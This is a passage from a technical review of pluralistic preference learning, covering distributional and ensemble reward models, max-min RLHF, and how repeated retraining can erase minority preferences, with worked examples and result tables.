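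The researchers trained both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels without indicating which labels were which. They measured the hidden conflict with r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two combined.

They also returned to the jailbreak test, in which an ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The distributional models did worse when used in the ordinary way, at 31% for the mean-and-variance version and 32% for the categorical one. When the researchers instead scored each answer by the first percentile of its distribution, a level its score should exceed 99% of the time, the rates fell to 20% and 13%, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.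 The improvement therefore came entirely from how they used the distribution. They did not train a policy on these reward models.

### Recognising divided pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues built two distributional reward models to find pairs of answers that annotators disagree about, which ordinary reward models miss. Their mean-and-variance model also learns from how strongly annotators preferred an answer. It treats a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted shares of these labels and their actual shares among annotators.

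For example, suppose two answers have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts 38% ties and 13% significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences. A plain choice between the answers would split 50/50 in both cases.

The other model, also trained with a KL loss, predicts how annotators' scores for an answer will be distributed across HelpSteer2's five-point scale. It measures divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest scores. The result is 0.09 if each has a probability of 30%, and 0.0025 if each has a probability of 5%.

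The researchers tested whether the models could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model predicts more disagreement for a randomly chosen pair that divided annotators than for a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
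| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, KL loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-score distribution | – | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset beat the best Bradley-Terry model by 0.16 AUROC. The distributional models also predicted annotators' choices about as well as ordinary reward models, whereas accuracy with the 2023 loss fell to 53% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. Still, an AUROC of 0.648 means that about a third of the time, the model ranks a pair that annotators agreed on as more divisive than one that split them.

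Zhang and colleagues used the five-score model to find divisive prompts in a benchmark, and left the training of policies on such rewards to future work. They suggest that developers could remove divided pairs from training or treat them separately. Removing these pairs would stop the majority's votes on them from pushing the policy toward A, but it would also delete the minority's votes for B.

### Why comparisons alone do not identify a variance

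A model can fit every comparison perfectly and still have the wrong variances. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all of a mean-and-variance model's predictions the same. In the 70/30 example, a gap of 0.74 with σ = 1 fits exactly as well as a gap of 7.4 with σ = 10.

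Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, these constants can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. The variances therefore cannot show which prompts divide people most. The multiplier also affects training, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by ten.

With only one pair of answers per prompt, even the order of their low percentiles is uncertain. Suppose that A's mean is 0.74 higher than B's. If A has a standard deviation of 1.41 and B has none, the model predicts a 70% preference for A. It predicts the same if the standard deviations are swapped. Ranking by the first percentile would rank B higher in the first case and A higher in the second.

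Fang and colleagues repair this with two anchor labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on a standard normal distribution, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put an answer above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. With 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. Besides the comparison loss, training uses a second loss that penalises wrong predictions about whether an answer falls below both thresholds, between them or above both.

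The strength labels that Zhang and colleagues used also help, because the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale. They do not fix the zero point, but this has no effect on rankings.

The method's weak point is the source of its anchor labels. Existing datasets rarely contain any, so Fang and colleagues made them with an external reward model or with DeepSeek-V4 models as judges. But the proof assumes that anchors and comparisons reflect the same varying human judgments. A single model's verdict on each answer contains no minority view, so the variance identified from these labels may reflect how predictable the judge is more than how divided people are.

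The anchors did improve some results. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors. On another test, PPE-P, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When the researchers used the reward to choose the best of several answers, using lower percentiles led to choices that a separate, stronger reward model scored higher. Because that stronger model gives each answer a single score, the test measures general quality and not how well minorities fare.

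### Distributions with several peaks

If half of annotators love an answer and half hate it, a normal distribution puts most of the probability in the middle, where no annotator's score falls. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a method from image generation. An existing 8-billion-parameter model processes the prompt and answer, and a small network then turns random noise into a score in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters.

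To train the network, the researchers add noise to known scores and have it predict the noise, using mean squared error as the loss. They trained one version on 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. They trained a second on 273,000 comparisons, with a Bradley-Terry loss added. Comparisons contain no scores, so the researchers supplied artificial ones that were always one point apart and do not measure how divided people were.

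They checked the ratings-based version against the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of answers. The table shows how often the model's scores formed separate clusters.

| Human ratings | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point of each other | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

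The model's distributions follow human disagreement only loosely. They showed clusters in more than a third of cases where people nearly agreed, and showed none in more than a third of cases where people were polarised. On helpfulness, their average Wasserstein distance from the human ratings was 0.80 points, against 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. On correctness, the baseline was closer to the human ratings on two of the three measures.

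The ratings-based version averaged 66.2 across six benchmark scores. An existing mean-and-variance model averaged 66.1, and ArmoRM, a model with ordinary scores trained on the same data, averaged 62.3. A policy trained with the ratings-based version through reinforcement learning scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot quality, compared with 71.5 for one trained with ArmoRM.

Wang and colleagues mainly average the 32 scores, both within and across attributes, which discards the clusters. They also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing among candidate answers. With 32 candidates, this raised accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8%. Neither result shows whether the approach serves a minority better.

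### Ensembles that match the vote

An ensemble can keep whole points of view separate. Each member is a scoring function with its own consistent ranking of answers, and each has a weight. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers,

total weight of members that prefer A to B = share of annotators who prefer A to B

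For the 70/30 example, two members are enough: one that prefers A, with weight 0.7, and one that prefers B, with weight 0.3. The error ε is the average squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

They prove that on the order of 1/ε ensemble members are enough. A sampling argument shows why. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and give each one's scoring function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share of the ensemble that prefers A has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The average squared error is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one choice of k annotators must do that well. For a squared error of 0.01, which is a typical miss of ten percentage points, 25 members are enough, however large the population.

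This guarantee is weak for rare preferences. An ensemble that represents 95% of people perfectly and leaves out the other 5% is never wrong by more than five percentage points, so its error is at most 0.0025. To rule out such an omission, developers would need a smaller error, which by the same argument requires more than 100 members. For a group of 1%, they would need more than 2,500.

Another theorem shows that developers can remove members that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. Halpern and colleagues intend this to protect against extreme views. However, the test counts disagreements and ignores their content, so it could also remove a harmless minority whose tastes differ from the majority's on most questions.

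Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so in practice the researchers add one member at a time. Each new member r minimises

(remaining error − σ(r(A) − r(B)))²

averaged over the comparisons, where σ is the Bradley-Terry function and the remaining error is the annotators' share for A minus the current ensemble's. The researchers then readjust all the weights. In the 70/30 example, a first member that prefers A leaves an error of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. This pushes the second member toward B, and the best weights are then 0.7 and 0.3.

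On four datasets, ensembles of two to four members matched the vote shares better than any single scoring function whose preference for one answer was counted as predicting a 100/0 split. This is a weak baseline, since a single Bradley-Terry model can predict a 70/30 split from the gap between its scores. The ensemble's main advantage is that its members rank answers differently, so developers can train a different policy on each. The researchers confirmed that the rankings differed but did not train the policies.

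The method needs several votes per comparison but not the annotators' identities. Without those identities, its members may not correspond to actual groups, because many mixtures of rankings produce the same pairwise shares. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that if all members have equal weight, splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence even though no one has changed their mind.

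### A separate reward for each group

If developers know who made each choice, they can train one reward model per group, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on that group's comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also handles cases where the groups are unknown. Its algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats.

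Max-min training then trains the policy to maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off, minus the usual KL penalty. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

Suppose each group gets a reward of 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other. If the policy gives A with probability q, the A group expects a reward of q and the B group expects 1 − q. If we ignore the KL penalty, the worse-off group does best when q is one half, whether the B group makes up 30% of people or 5%. Max-min training can therefore give a small group far more than its share. But if a third answer gives both groups 0.6, the policy should produce only that answer, and B disappears even though its supporters now get 0.6 instead of 0.5.

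Deciding which group is worst off also requires a common scale. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) notes that comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it could stop that group from ever counting as worst off. The paper assumes a restricted form of reward to make groups comparable.

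Chakraborty and colleagues first tested a single reward model shared by two groups of users with opposing tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate both groups. When the groups were equally large, the reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained policies based on Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. In one test, the max-min policy, trained with evenly sized groups, won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A policy trained with a single reward model, also on equal groups, won 56.0% and 52.0%. With a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%, but that comparison is less fair because the group sizes differ.

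Mukherjee and colleagues varied the minority's share from 1% to 20% in a film-review task and found that max-min training helped small groups much less. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when its share reached roughly 20%. The objective favours the worst-off group, but it relies on a reward model trained only on that group's comparisons. The model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the error for a group that supplies 1% of the data is about ten times what it would be if the group supplied all the data.

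The 20% figure comes from one task and a small model, GPT-2. The error depends on how many comparisons a group supplies, so a larger dataset should lower the threshold.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning one set of features from everyone's comparisons and using each group's comparisons only to learn that group's weights on those features. The table shows the minority's average score with separate features and with shared features. The second task was to provide solutions to school maths problems, but a minority mostly wanted guiding questions.

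| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In the maths task, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%. The groups in both tasks also had some preferences in common, so the method should help less with a preference that nobody else shares. *PAFO* (2026) also uses the majority's data. It trains a reward model on everyone's data, then continues training it on the minority's.

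In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of using separate reward models. They simulated 971 comparisons by 60 raters, split evenly into three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of held-out choices correctly. Sorting the data into three clusters and training a reward model on each raised this to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

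The gain in overall accuracy is large, but the study is weak evidence about minorities. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority, yet each of the three groups had 20 raters. With a quarter of the raters held out, each group's accuracy is measured on roughly 80 comparisons and could easily be off by ten points, so the change in the gap may be due to chance. The study also trained only a reward model, not a policy.

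### Two answers with the same mean

A choice between a bland answer and a divisive one illustrates the effect on a policy. Suppose everyone scores the bland answer 5 out of 10. The divisive answer gets 9 from 20% of people and 4 from the other 80%, so its mean is also 5. The reference model gives the two answers equal probability. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the divisive answer.

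| What the policy maximises | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score from comparisons | 20% | 1 in a million |
| Mean score | 50% | 50% |
| Mean score, if the bland answer gets 5.1 | 48% | 27% |
| 10th percentile of scores | 27% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Score of one sampled ensemble member | 41% | 20% |

The mean does better than the Bradley-Terry score here because it uses ratings, which record how much the 20% like the answer. The spread of scores protects nobody if developers average the scores before optimisation. Average reward is linear, so maximising the average reward across several scoring functions gives exactly the same policy as maximising the reward from their mean. If the bland answer's score rises to 5.1, the divisive answer's share at β = 0.01 falls from 50% to one in 22,000, even if its supporters love it.

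*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two opposed rewards cancel out and leave the policy nothing to learn from. The paper's alternative, ROSA, trains on the distribution of rewards. With four rewards that favoured maths solutions of different lengths, ROSA solved as many problems as ordinary training and still produced solutions of all four lengths.

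A low percentile does use the spread, but it penalizes the divisive answer, which scores 4 at the 10th percentile while the bland answer scores 5. This makes sense for harm, where a few strong objections may be a good reason to avoid an answer. It protects people who dislike an answer, but not those who love one that others dislike. A high percentile would do the reverse, since the divisive answer scores 9 at the 90th percentile and the bland one still scores 5.

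For the last row, the ensemble has one member for the 80% and another for the 20%. Developers train a separate policy on each member's scores and draw one at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight. When β is small, and optimisation therefore strong, each policy almost always gives its own group's favourite, so the divisive answer appears about 20% of the time, in line with its supporters' share. Under a single reward, strong optimisation nearly eliminates a minority's answer.

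If developers train a single policy and draw a new member to supply the reward at each training step, the draws average out and the policy again maximises the members' mean reward.

If the system draws a policy at random instead of letting users choose one, someone in the 20% still gets the bland answer four times out of five. Reweighting the policies also cannot recover an answer that none of them produces. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* puts it, calibration "cannot create support for an omitted one".

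### Tests over several rounds

None of the models that learn disagreement from annotators' labels appears to have gone through repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Max-min training, the anchored models and the diffusion model each produced policies, but only in a single round.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) is the closest test, using a mixture of ready-made reward functions. It repeatedly retrained image generators on outputs selected by one, two or three rewards, with one reward drawn from the mixture for each choice. Image quality was measured with FID, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. FID worsened to between 60 and 72 with a single reward, settled between 52 and 58 with two, and stayed near 44 with three. Scores on a given reward stayed varied mainly when that reward was part of the mixture. When a two-reward mixture left out the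 aesthetic-quality reward, variety in aesthetic scores fell to roughly the level seen with a single reward.

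## Why fairness in each round can still lose a minority

Ensembles and group-specific rewards can make a single round of training fairer, but a developer who checks fairness one round at a time may still lose a minority's preferred answers over many rounds. Per-round fairness is any condition that a developer can check using only the current round. Long-run preservation is the stronger requirement that the probability of the minority's preferred answers stay above some fixed positive level, however many rounds the developer runs.

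Per-round fairness can mean at least four things:

- Equal voice: every person is equally likely to supply a judgment.
- Proportional output: the model gives each answer as often as people prefer it.
- Equal results: groups do equally well on some measure, such as the error rate.
- Symmetric influence: if two parties swapped preferences, the outcome would stay the same.

Of these, only proportional output guarantees long-run preservation, and only if the developer matches the whole population's shares in every round.

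### Equal voice and the effect of chance

Suppose 2% of people hold some view and a developer asks 100 people chosen at random. Everyone has an equal chance of being asked, but the chance that none of the 100 holds the view is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If none does, a model that imitated their judgments exactly would never express the view.

If the developer asks 100 new people in every round, the view will probably return soon. The chance of missing it five times in a row is about one in 24,000. The risk of losing the view is much greater when each round draws only on the one before. Suppose that after the first round the developer replaces the annotators with a program that picks each new judgment at random from the previous round's 100. The program has no bias against the view, but it can't bring the view back once a round lacks it.

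This process is the Wright-Fisher model from population genetics, which describes how a gene variant becomes more or less common by chance when each generation is a random sample of the last. If k of the last 100 judgments support the view, the number in the next round follows a binomial distribution with 100 draws and a probability of k/100. The probability of eventual loss follows in three steps:

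1. The expected number of supporters in the next round is 100 × k/100 = k. Averaged over all the ways chance could turn out, the view's share therefore stays at 2% in every future round.
2. A count of 0 or 100 is permanent, because later rounds have only one view to copy. Such a count is called an absorbing state. From any other count there is always some chance of reaching one, so the process eventually does.
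3. Let L be the probability of ending at 0. The final share is then 0 with probability L and 100% with probability 1 − L, which makes its average 1 − L. Since the average is still 2%, L is 98%.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that a view's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share, so a 30% minority would disappear with probability 70%. If 100 developers ran the process separately with a view that started at 2%, about 98 would end up with models that never expressed it and about two with models that expressed nothing else. The view's average share across all the models would still be fair, at about 2%.

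Chance alone is a serious threat to a rare view in a small dataset, but it acts slowly in a large one. Suresh and colleagues show that the chance of losing a view by round t is at most exp(−c × g(t)), where c is the expected number of supporters in the first sample, g(1) = 1, and g(t + 1) = 1 − exp(−g(t)). For a view with 2% support, c is 2 with 100 judgments, and the chance of loss is at most 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten. With 10,000 judgments, c is 200, and the chance is at most about 2% even after 100 rounds.

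*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows the same effect in text. Riis fitted a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to about four million words of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. In each generation, the model produced new text that replaced all the old text, and Riis fitted the model again to the new text. After 12 generations, only 47% of the original distinct words and 21% of the distinct three-word sequences survived.

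These are words, not preferences, but nobody selected against the ones that vanished. In a smaller test, Riis added rare spelling variants to Jane Austen's novels. Repeated copying reduced the variants but also removed rare words that belonged in the text. Rare preferences would be lost by chance in the same way as labelling mistakes.

### Fresh annotators and retained data

Keeping some of the latest data slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. When the model replaced only half of the Doyle text each time, 84% of the distinct words survived all 12 generations. In Riis's equations, replacing half of the data gives each round's change a quarter of the variance it has under full replacement. The average share still doesn't change, so by the same argument as before, the 2% view's share tends to zero with probability 98%.

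Fresh annotators remove the absorbing state. Suppose that each judgment has a one in ten chance of coming from a new, randomly chosen person and otherwise copies one from the last round. If the view's last share was x, the chance that a new judgment supports it is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × x

Even when x is zero, each judgment has a 0.2% chance of supporting the view. The chance that at least one of 100 judgments supports it is about 18%, so a missing view returns after five or six rounds on average, though it can still be absent for long periods.

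Retaining the original data gives a firmer guarantee. If the developer trains each round on the first 100 judgments plus 100 copied ones, and two of the originals support the view, its share of the training data cannot fall below 1%. This works only if the original sample included the view, which has a probability of about 87%.

Real language models, however, usually give every possible answer some probability, even one missing from their latest training data. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, compare lasting variety in such systems to genetic mutation, which can offset chance losses. They imitate mutation in image generators by randomly leaving out the text prompt in 20% of training examples. Together with gradually weakening the prompt's influence as each image is generated, this slowed the decline in image quality on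 all four of their datasets.

Their experiments also show that retaining original data has limits. Even when real images made up 90% of the training set, FID, a measure on which higher scores mean worse images, about doubled over six rounds. Keeping original examples of a kind of output in the training set doesn't ensure that the model will continue to produce it well.

### Proportional to whom?

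If a model matched the whole population's preferences after every round, it would by definition preserve every stable view. Many methods described as proportional guarantee less. For example, from an even starting point, one round at β = 1 gives B its full 30%, but repeating the same rule and refreshing the reference each round drives B toward zero.

Developers may also match the preferences of the people who take part in the current round rather than those of the whole population. Suppose a group's share of annotators falls from 5% to 1% because its members stop using the product the developer recruits from. A model that matches the annotators exactly will then give the group's answer 1% of the time instead of 5%. The answer becomes rarer even though every round passes the proportionality test and nobody has changed their mind.

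### Equal results when people can leave

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, study this kind of departure. They consider systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people from two groups, with examples such as loans, medical diagnosis and speech recognition. For each group,

users next round = current users × retention rate + new arrivals

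The retention rate is the share of users who stay each round, and it depends on how the system treats them. If retention and arrivals are constant, a group's size settles at arrivals / (1 − retention rate). Suppose 95 people from a majority and 5 from a minority arrive each round. If 90% of the majority's users stay but 50% of the minority's do, the groups settle at 950 and 10 users, so the minority makes up about 1% of users despite being 5% of arrivals.

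The gap can widen because developers usually minimise the average error across all current users. When a group shrinks, its errors count for less, so the next decision rule fits it less well and more of its members leave. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a group whose share begins to fall keeps losing share in every later round. The theorem assumes that both groups start in proportion to their arrivals and are growing, and that increasing one group's share always improves its treatment and worsens the other group's.

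Fairness constraints do not necessarily stop this loop. The table shows the four constraints that Zhang and colleagues compare, in the case where errors drive people away.

| Constraint | What it equalises | Keeps groups in proportion to arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fairness | The score needed for a "yes" | Not in general |
| Equal opportunity | How often unqualified people get a "yes" | Not in general |
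| Statistical parity | How often each group gets a "yes" | Not in general |
| Equalised loss | The error rate | Yes |

Equalised loss works because it makes both groups equally likely to leave. If people left because of refusals rather than errors, the system would need a different constraint. In simulations with artificial data, one group came to dominate under each of the other three constraints, even when more members of the other group were arriving.

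A similar mismatch could occur in preference training. Suppose a developer checks that the reward model predicts both groups' choices equally well. The model passes because the groups agree on most prompts. The developer then trains the policy with a small β, and the policy nearly always gives the majority's answer on prompts where the groups disagree. Users decide whether to stay based on the answers they get, not the reward model's accuracy, so minority users are more likely to leave. If the developer recruits the next round's annotators from the remaining users, the minority will have fewer votes.

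Equalising the right measure can also fail to help the minority. In the example above, the developer could worsen the majority's experience until only 50% of its users stayed. The majority would settle at 190 users and the minority at 10, which restores the minority's 5% share without keeping any more of its members. A model that never gives B can also produce equal results across groups, as when max-min training settles on a compromise answer.

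Zhang and colleagues warn that a disadvantaged group may disappear from the system. Under their equation, this cannot happen while newcomers keep joining the group at a constant rate, because the group always has at least as many members as arrived in the latest round. Its share could approach zero if it stopped attracting newcomers, or if almost nobody left the other group.

The evidence is also mostly theoretical. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on real income data, but the data didn't record anyone leaving, so they had to assume how people would respond to errors. When it is known why people leave, they suggest choosing a constraint by finding the decisions that bring the long-run ratio of the groups closest to the ratio of their arrivals. They acknowledge that developers often don't know why people leave.

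### Symmetric influence and the Alignment Game

Even if nobody leaves, repeated selection can remove one party's favourite answers. *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati and colleagues, describes a loop in which a model's owner selects the outputs that train the next model, and the public then selects which of that model's outputs join the public data.

Both parties choose by the Bradley-Terry model, extended to pools of several outputs. The owner and the public each have a fixed reward for every answer, and a party's favourites are the answers to which it gives its highest reward. The paper describes three outcomes:

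| The two parties' favourites | What survives in the long run |
|---|---|
| Identical | The shared favourites |
| Partly overlapping | Only the favourites that both share |
| Entirely different | Among the owner's favourites, those the public likes most |

The paper's central theorem concerns parties whose favourites differ. It states that such a process cannot have all three of these properties:

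- Full coverage: the answers that are favourites of only one party keep a probability above zero, for both parties.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the two parties' rewards does not change the outcome.
- Independence from the starting point: any two initial models that can produce every answer lead to the same result.

Full coverage is a form of long-run preservation. If the theorem holds, a process that treats both parties equally and always reaches the same final outcome must lose something that only one of them likes best.

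### Does the owner decide what survives?

Falahati and colleagues conclude that moving first gives the owner control when the owner and the public have different favourites. In their equations, however, the public has no influence, because the next model's distribution depends only on the owner's selections from the current model. If the owner likes two answers equally, their relative probabilities never change, whichever the public prefers. The paper says the public narrows down the owner's favourites, but this can happen only if the public's selections also shape later models.

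Suppose that they do. With very large pools, each selection multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of the selector's reward, as in the earlier analysis by Ferbach and colleagues. After t full cycles,

probability of x ∝ initial probability of x × exp(t × (owner's reward for x + public's reward for x))

In the long run, the answer with the highest total reward takes over. It does not matter who selects first, since the order of multiplication makes no difference. Consider three answers that are equally common at the start:

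| Answer | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The paper's result predicts that A will survive because it is the owner's only favourite. But C, which is nobody's favourite, makes up more than 99% of outputs after five cycles. If C is not available, the public's favourite, B, wins. The paper's results for the other two regimes still hold in this test, because an answer that both parties like best always has the highest total.

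The order of selection can matter when the pools are small. Suppose only A and B are available, they start out equally common, and each party chooses between two outputs at a time. Direct calculation shows that A takes over if the owner selects first and B takes over if the public does. But if A starts at 40% instead of 50%, B takes over even when the owner selects first.

This version also gives both parties a reason to exaggerate, whereas Falahati and colleagues prove that neither can gain by misreporting its preferences. With large pools and all three answers available, the owner could act as if A were worth 6 instead of 3. A's total would rise to 6, A would replace C, and the owner's true reward would rise from 2.5 to 3. In practice, the owner would exaggerate by choosing A more consistently than its real preference warrants.

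The paper's experiments don't settle the question. In one experiment, GPT-2 models generated short texts, and the owner and the public preferred different lengths. When their preferred ranges did not overlap, the average length settled at around four words. The paper says the public preferred five or six words, but it gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words would be a compromise outside both parties' ranges if the owner preferred one to three, but it would be within the owner's range if the owner preferred three to four.

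In another experiment, the outputs were points on a plane and each party preferred a different circle. The points ended up within the owner's circle. The public's selections did feed back into the training data here, but the owner selected 100 points per round and the public only 50, so the owner's selecting first may not explain the result. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026) repeats the conclusion that the order of selection is critical.

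### Testing the impossibility theorem

The version with large pools and two-way feedback shows the theorem's trade-off. When one answer has the highest total, the process has symmetric influence and ends in the same place from every start, but it loses every other answer. If A and B tied for the highest total, both would survive in their starting proportions, so the process would have full coverage and symmetric influence, but its result would depend on where it started.

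However, the theorem is too broad if it covers every process in which people select by the Bradley-Terry model. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, a later paper by the same researchers, lets chance decide whose preferences govern each selection. Suppose that there are only two answers, that the owner's reward for A is 3 higher than for B, and that the public's reward for B is 3 higher than for A. If a coin toss decides who makes each selection and the pools are large, then

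A's new share = ½ × σ(L + 3) + ½ × σ(L − 3)

where L is A's current log-odds and σ is the Bradley-Terry function. If A starts at 90%, its share falls to 65% after one round and 53% after two, and it then approaches 50%. It approaches 50% from every other starting point between 0 and 100% as well. Both favourites survive, swapping the parties changes nothing, and the starting point has no effect on the outcome. All three properties hold together.

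The process succeeds because each party's selections enter the data separately. When the owner and the public take turns at random, an output has to satisfy only the party whose turn it is, whereas it would have to satisfy both to survive if they selected in sequence.

However, giving two parties equal turns does not give every person an equal say. If the public's side were a 5% minority and made only 5% of the selections, B could still disappear. With a reward gap of 2 on each side, B would lose about half its remaining share in each round once it was rare. This would happen even with unlimited samples, so it is separate from the effect of chance.

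The theorem also doesn't apply when enough fresh data is added each round, because Falahati and colleagues assume that the original data eventually become a negligible share of the total. Suppose instead that a tenth of every round's training data comes from a fixed source in which A and B are equally common, and that both parties select the rest in sequence from large pools. With totals of 3 for A and 4 for B, A settles at about 8% whatever its initial share. The result is the same if the parties swap rewards, so all three properties hold again. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) likewise treats mixing a reference distribution into the training data as stabilising when selectors have different preferences.

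The assumption of fixed preferences is harder to test. If the public came to like whatever the owner selected, the two parties' favourites would converge and the conflict would disappear, but the public would also lose the original preference that symmetric influence should have protected. Wei and colleagues, whose theory lets users' tastes change, suggest extending it to several groups that use the same model. Each group's choices would then affect the others' preferences through the model's outputs. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the groups would come to agree or remain distinct.

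## Conditions under which a minority persists

A minority's favourite answer can survive repeated training, even without fresh data, if the minority makes some of the selections alone and cares enough about the result. The previous section described a balanced case, in which a coin toss decided whether the owner or the public made each selection. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* develops the general theory, called "pluralistic curation", which also covers groups that make very unequal numbers of selections.

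### Taking turns to select

For each selection, the model produces a pool of candidate outputs. With probability q, the minority chooses one of them, and otherwise the majority does. Selection and retraining otherwise work as in the Alignment Game. A developer can set q to the minority's share of the population or to any other value. With very large pools, one round gives

new probability of y = old probability of y × [q × exp(r₁(y))/Z₁ + (1 − q) × exp(r₂(y))/Z₂]

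where r₁ is the minority's reward for output y, r₂ is the majority's, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) over the model's current outputs.

The minority will sometimes pick one of the majority's favourites, especially if the pool contains little else. The researchers call this leakage. Its size, κ, is the weight the minority gives to a majority favourite relative to one of its own. If the minority prefers its own answer by odds of 10 to 1, κ is 0.1.

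Leakage determines how much of the model's output the minority is sure to keep. Let b be the current share of minority favourites, and suppose that all other outputs are majority favourites. On the minority's turns, at least b/(b + κ(1 − b)) of the selected outputs are minority favourites. Since the minority gets a fraction q of the turns, b must grow whenever b + κ(1 − b) is less than q. If κ is smaller than q, the minority's long-run share is therefore at least

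(q − κ)/(1 − κ)

The majority's leakage, κ′, gives a corresponding upper limit of q/(1 − κ′). Both limits approach q as the two groups' preferences become stronger.

The proof assumes that the model can produce both groups' favourites at the start and that all other outputs lose probability in every round. A compromise that both groups like fairly well can violate the second assumption.

### How strongly a minority must care

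With only two answers, the long-run share has an exact formula. Suppose that the minority prefers B by odds of x to 1 and the majority prefers A by the same odds. When B is very rare, each round multiplies its share by about

q × x + (1 − q)/x

This is greater than 1, so that B recovers, only if x is greater than (1 − q)/q. B's share then settles at

(q × x − (1 − q)) / (x − 1)

| Minority's share of turns | Odds needed to survive | B's share at odds of 3 | At odds of 10 | At odds of 100 |
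|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 10% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| 20% | 4 | 0% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
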